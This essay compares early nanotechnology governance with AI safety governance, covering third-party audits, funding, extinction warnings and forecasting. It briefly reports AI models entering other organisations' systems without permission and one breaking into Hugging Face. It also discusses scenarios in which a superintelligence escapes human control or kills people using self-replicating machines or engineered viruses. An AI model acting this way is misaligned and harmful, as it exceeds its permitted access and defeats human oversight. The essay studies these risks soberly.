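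The greatest difference between the nanotechnology and AI cases is who does the testing. Nanomaterial firms described their own products, and few agreed to new safety tests. The outside evaluators METR and Apollo examine AI models directly, sometimes along with the company's internal records, and can publish conclusions that the company dislikes.

AI companies have also disclosed embarrassing incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI reported similar incidents. Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents the companies did not disclose. California defines a critical safety incident narrowly, so some of these disclosures may have gone beyond what the law required.

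The two records are otherwise much alike. In both, companies set the terms on which outsiders got information, possibly for honest commercial reasons. Nanomaterial firms shared little about toxicity, and Anthropic showed METR its most sensitive evidence but withheld most of it from everyone else. The Accord's first deadlines also reward participation more than findings, because a company can meet them by hiring someone.

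Binding rules came faster for AI than for nanotechnology. California had a law about two years after the first White House commitments, and it consists largely of duties that companies had already accepted in Seoul. Reynolds had hoped that the Foresight Guidelines would give legislators a sensible text to borrow. The companies' frameworks did so because they described existing systems that the companies' own staff were already testing. The critics' old worry about delay still applies at the federal level, where Trump has resisted new safety rules and can point to the Accord as a reason to wait.

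By February 2027 outsiders will be able to ask all six signatories who their auditor is, what the auditor may see, whether it may publish without the company's approval, and whether it may reveal that the company has removed something. METR has already answered the last two questions for its work at Anthropic, and Apollo has secured a right to explain the limits on its work at OpenAI. If Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX give their auditors less than that, the Accord's audits will be weak.

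## Whether the comparison between nanotechnology and AI holds

The comparison between nanotechnology and AI is easier to defend for self-governance than for warnings. Nanomaterial firms and AI companies were both selling products when governments asked them for voluntary disclosure. Drexler warned about a machine that existed only in his calculations, whereas people who warn about AI are mostly talking about successors to systems that companies already sell.

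### Hypothetical machines and working systems

Nobody has built a replicator, and Open Philanthropy found little agreement on whether, how or when anyone could develop the kind of manufacturing that might lead to one. Smalley and Drexler had no experiment that could settle their argument.

People who argue about AI have incidents to examine. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the non-profit Redwood Research investigated after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, the White House's AI task force ordered a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models at its first meeting that October. It also assigned one official to set up a way to report incidents.

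These incidents show that a company can lose control of a model for a while, but that a far more capable one could permanently take power from people is still an extrapolation. A sceptic reading about AI extinction today is therefore somewhat like a chemist reading about grey goo in 2003. But people who warn about AI extrapolate from earlier versions of the same technology, while Drexler had to extrapolate from living cells to machines made of quite different materials.

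Nanotechnology researchers could also abandon the frightening idea of tiny robots without harming their work. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a writer with a degree in the subject, points to quantum dots in television screens and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Both came from chemistry and did not depend on tiny robots, so companies could drop the robots and eventually the word "nano" as well. The writer doubts that AI could do the same, because its name has described the ambition to build thinking machines since 1956, and the conversational skill that made ChatGPT famous is also the product.

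The essay's point about hype applies equally to danger. A chemist who made nanotubes in 2003 could call assemblers impossible and lose nothing, but an AI company that said the same of human-level systems would contradict what it tells its investors. AI companies can still argue that such systems will be safe, but they cannot easily call them impossible, which was the reply that did Drexler the most harm.

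### Who is giving the warning

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, agreeing that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center, an American non-profit, wanted experts who privately held this view to learn how many others shared it.

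According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Other signatories included the people who wrote the standard AI textbook, professors at Chinese universities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Drexler never had support of this kind from chemists. Drexler (2018) recalled in a talk that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, chaired his doctoral committee. The closest Drexler came to an endorsement from a leading chemist was Smalley's early enthusiasm, which didn't last.

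The signatures show that concern about extinction is respectable among AI researchers, but not that it is correct. The signatories gave no probability and endorsed no policy, and no leader from Meta signed. A scientist's prestige can also mislead people. Smalley had a Nobel Prize when he criticized a design that Drexler had not proposed. But he was probably right that nobody would build an assembler soon, so his expert opinion had some value even though his reasons were poor.

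### What followed the statement

AI safety research is not poorly funded, so catastrophe warnings do not always deprive a field of money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main private funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Manifund is a charity that makes such grants itself.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 409 | 1,000 |
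| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The totals are rough because some money is counted twice when funders give through one another, and Coefficient Giving's billion covers catastrophic risks in general. Even so, the 2026 figure is larger than the $1.45 billion that the American government requested for its entire nanotechnology programme that year. The Foresight Institute took in less than $1 million in 2013.

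The British and American governments also each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, six months after the statement. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, runs a research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

It is harder to show that the statement caused any of this. ChatGPT had come out six months earlier and could have prompted the statement, the institutes and the donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on extinction risk, provides a rough test because it publishes annual totals. It gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. If the statement had increased the fund's giving, one would expect the jump to come sooner. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety grew faster. It was about $46 million in 2023, according to Longterm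 Wiki, an online reference that uses AI models to check its entries, and roughly nine times that in 2025, though the two figures may not cover the same grants.

The warnings did not stop the money from arriving, but they may not have attracted it either. AI was making some potential donors very rich, which probably helped.

### Money on both sides

A great deal of money was at stake in both cases. The essay on nanotechnology and AI cites a 2002 American government forecast that the nanotechnology market would exceed $1 trillion by 2015, and puts federal spending on nanotechnology since 2001 at about $45 billion. Its author estimates that investment in AI, most of it private, is at least ten times that. If $45 billion gave researchers a reason to distance themselves from an embarrassing idea, AI companies and their investors have a much stronger motive to dismiss warnings that might slow them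 down.

Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that can spend without limit), began in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Hashim writes that its aim was to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026 it was reporting no new donations, and funds that favoured AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections. Curi reported the same change in *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026). Drexler's allies had no comparable funds and could not protect a single study in the 2003 nanotechnology bill.

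Much of the money behind warnings about AI comes from AI itself, a conflict of interest that Drexler did not have. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, lists employees of the leading companies and the OpenAI Foundation among the sources, and suspects that the two best-known individual donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also have large financial stakes in AI. Stan describes the next wave of funding as dependent on two stock-market listings, of which Anthropic's has since taken place. Donors whose fortunes are in AI shares would lose money if development paused for long, and a crash would cut the safety budget. Coefficient Giving usually gives away its stakes in the AI companies it invests in, so that its policy grants do not benefit a company it partly owns. This solves part of the problem but does not affect the donors' own holdings.

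In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (2026), Ahmed accuses AI companies of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals and to gain influence over regulation. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint in 2003, when people in the nanotechnology industry said that warnings would hurt business. Ahmed's accusation is plausible for some executives, since large companies can bear costly rules more easily. But it does not explain why professors with no company to protect signed the statement. It also does not fit Brockman, who put money into opposing regulation even though his own chief executive had signed.

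### Forecasts and the charge of crying wolf

At a conference in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said there was "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. The criticism has some force against nanotechnology forecasters, who gave dates. Drexler's fifteen-year forecast for major applications expired in 2007, and Joy's twenty-year forecast for assemblers expired in 2020. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning about AI, guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

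By contrast, recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares eighteen months of forecasts with the results. In 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. It reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI model's solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

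Two anonymous websites have collected evidence for the opposite view. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes back to 1958, when the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years; it took thirty-nine. In 1970 Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within eight years. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports that four of the five prominent recent forecasts that had come due by September 2026 had missed their dates.

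These results can all be correct because they concern different kinds of forecasts. The older forecasters assumed that their methods would scale, much as Drexler assumed that physics would permit a factory once engineers filled in the details. The Ledger tracks dramatic announcements, often by company leaders, whom Todd also found slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. For someone preparing for a danger, an announcement that comes true a year late is not much of a false alarm. Todd's other forecasters predicted measurable quantities such as test scores and revenue.

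Sceptics also use failed predictions about one subject to discredit warnings about another. Hinton once said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better, but the profession still exists. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), Bolt treats Hinton's admission of the mistake as a reason to discount gloomy claims about AI in general. The mistake is a good reason to doubt Hinton's predictions of when AI will replace workers, since that depends on hospitals, patients and regulators as well as software. It is much less relevant to whether developers can control a very capable system.

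Most prominent warnings of extinction, including the 2023 statement, give no date. This protects the people who make them from Joy's fate, but it also gives fair-minded sceptics nothing to check. Accurate forecasts of progress don't test these warnings, because they show only that the capabilities are coming sooner than most people thought. They do weaken the objection that the danger is too remote to worry about, which was a strong objection to fears of grey goo.

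In the same 2018 talk, Drexler said that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and "now it's the other way around". If he was right, a field can recover from decades of embarrassing predictions once its technology starts to work.

### Near and distant harms

People who worry about AI fall roughly into two groups. One is concerned with harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and surveillance, and the other with what much more capable systems might do. The first group often regards the second's claims as advertising. In *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (2026), written for a policy school at the University of Michigan, Coyne describes both talk of human extinction and promises to cure cancer as hype. This dispute overlaps with one about the pace of change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject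 the picture of imminent superintelligence in the scenario *AI 2027* and explain why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, warn that this kind of division reduces both groups' influence. They expect the rules and public understanding of a new technology to become harder to change after an early period. If experts spend that period quarrelling in public, they may "poison the well", and politicians may come to see them as competing interest groups instead of experts with a common purpose. Stix and Maas propose using an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about extinction could both support independent testing.

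Stix and Maas write that nanotechnology "arguably suffered" from its divisions, which culminated in the Drexler–Smalley debate, and they call the affair a missed opportunity for political engagement. They contrast it with two successes, the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and a network of scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. The network's members agreed on concrete goals and kept up links with officials and with Soviet colleagues, and Stix and Maas credit them with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences.

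The nanotechnology example does not fit their argument very well. Drexler and Smalley disagreed about whether the machine Drexler proposed could exist, not about near and distant harms. Smalley was not campaigning about any present harm and saw no need for special vigilance over particles. The closer counterpart to today's near-harms group would be scientists such as Colvin, who wanted more money for testing particles. In Britain, alarm about grey goo even helped those concerned about particles, because it led to the inquiry that called for particle research.

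How much harm the quarrel did is also unclear. The letters came too late to affect the nanotechnology Act, which required research on ethical and environmental questions anyway. The record does support Kaplan and Radin's view, on which Stix and Maas rely, that magazines turned uncertainty into a polarised quarrel. The quarrel probably damaged discussion among scientists by making it harder to take a middle position like Jones's, but there is little sign that it reduced their influence on government.

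A different episode from 2003 fits their proposal better. Believers and sceptics could both have supported the House bill's feasibility study, each expecting it to prove them right. Drexler had asked for an independent review, and Smalley ignored the request. If Smalley had agreed, the two would have had an incompletely theorized agreement, and the industry's lobbyists would have found it harder to dismiss the study as science fiction.

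Their account of Asilomar is too flattering. They credit the conference with forthright public discussion, whereas Lin-Easton complained that the organisers had kept the public out. The general advice to cooperate is still sensible. The American government seems able to attend to both kinds of harm at once. In the same October week that the White House task force met, Hashim and Irwin reported that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors.

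### Molecular machines in AI scenarios

Drexler's machines now appear in arguments about AI risk as something a hostile AI might build. In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky sketched how a superintelligence might kill everyone. It would design "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves from elements in the air. They would spread around the planet on the wind, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike at the same moment. He offered this as a minimum, assuming that a superintelligence could think of something better.

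Émile Torres, a philosopher hostile to the movement, called the idea "patently ridiculous", and other sceptics have cited the nanotechnology as their reason for rejecting the whole argument about AI. The wording also hurt the idea's credibility. Yudkowsky appears to have coined the phrase, so a reader who looked it up in the scientific literature would have found nothing, and chemists use "diamondoid" for a particular family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons. He later dropped the phrase.

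The experimental record gives the critics a reasonable case. Starting in 2008, the Nottingham physicist Moriarty tried to do chemistry on diamond by pressing it with a fine tip. After ten months his group had only a few blurred images of the surface. Whenever the end of the tip lost its shape, they had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and start again. They then turned to silicon, which is easier to work with, and operated a mechanical switch made of atoms. In 2023 Moriarty said that nobody had yet assembled even a crude three-dimensional structure with a probe microscope, and that "marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon".

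Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the right comparison is with what a million cooperating superintelligences could work out in a few years, not with human laboratories. The main question is whether progress is limited by intelligence or by experiment. If better theory would be enough, Moriarty's ten months would be weak evidence of what an AI could do. But if progress depends on preparing samples and finding out why the last attempt failed, even a brilliant designer would have to wait for the laboratory, and building an automated one would take time.

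Another defence does not depend on nanotechnology. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI could combine engineered organisms with ordinary machines, or build full-sized robot factories that copy themselves. These would multiply more slowly than grey goo, but they could still let the AI manage without people.

If this is right, it is also a good reason to leave the nanobots out. Suppose a reader gives AI a 20 per cent chance of escaping human control and molecular machines a 5 per cent chance of being feasible. A story that depends on both has a probability of about 1 per cent, and the reader may take this as the probability of the danger. The actual claim is that some route would work, which could be far more likely. Someone who thinks molecular machines are the most likely route has an honest reason to mention them. Anyone else could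 make the argument just as well with computer intrusion or an engineered virus, since no Nobel laureate has called either of them impossible, as one did with molecular machines.

The evidence that nanobots cost the argument credibility consists of individual sceptics who say so. Some of them might have found another objection.

### What one historical case can show

Researchers have examined the common comparison between AI and nuclear weapons much more closely than the one between AI and nanotechnology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear comparison. Critics usually object that the technologies differ too much, since software is harder to detect than uranium, and private companies rather than governments lead AI development. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the likeness is weak. It can supply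 concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a new situation precisely. It can make bold proposals thinkable, because governments once seriously discussed international control of atomic energy. It can also show, partly through the differences between the two technologies, what is unlikely to work.

Nanotechnology is most useful for the last purpose. For example, critics pushed Drexler out of respectable science by arguing that his machine was impossible. That argument is hard to make about AI, so advice designed to pre-empt it matters less than it did for him.

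Hatz also lists limits of the method. The philosopher Toby Ord observed of the Manhattan Project that history can't be rerun with one decision changed. Other researchers in the review noted that a single case is a sample of one and that the surviving record may be biased. These problems are acute for grey goo, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Drexler had chosen a duller name in 1986, and much of the testimony about the name's effects comes from Drexler and his opponents.

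Authors also tend to find the lesson they were looking for. Stix and Maas treat nanotechnology as a failure of cooperation, Maynard and Dudley as a success for broad participation, and the essay on hype as a success for patient funding. Each description fits some part of the history. A single case can refute a universal claim, such as that catastrophe warnings always produce a public backlash, and it can show that a mechanism is possible, but it can't show how often the mechanism operates.

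The atomic scientists may be a closer match for people who warn about AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, compared the 2023 signatories to nuclear scientists before the bomb. Before the bomb existed, the leading physicist Leó Szilárd tried to prevent a catastrophe by urging colleagues to keep their research secret and by alerting politicians. The researcher Katja Grace, whose study Hatz summarises, judged that he had at best limited or ambiguous success. Szilárd got a hearing that Drexler never had because he was a respected insider and the technology was real, but governments still built the bomb.
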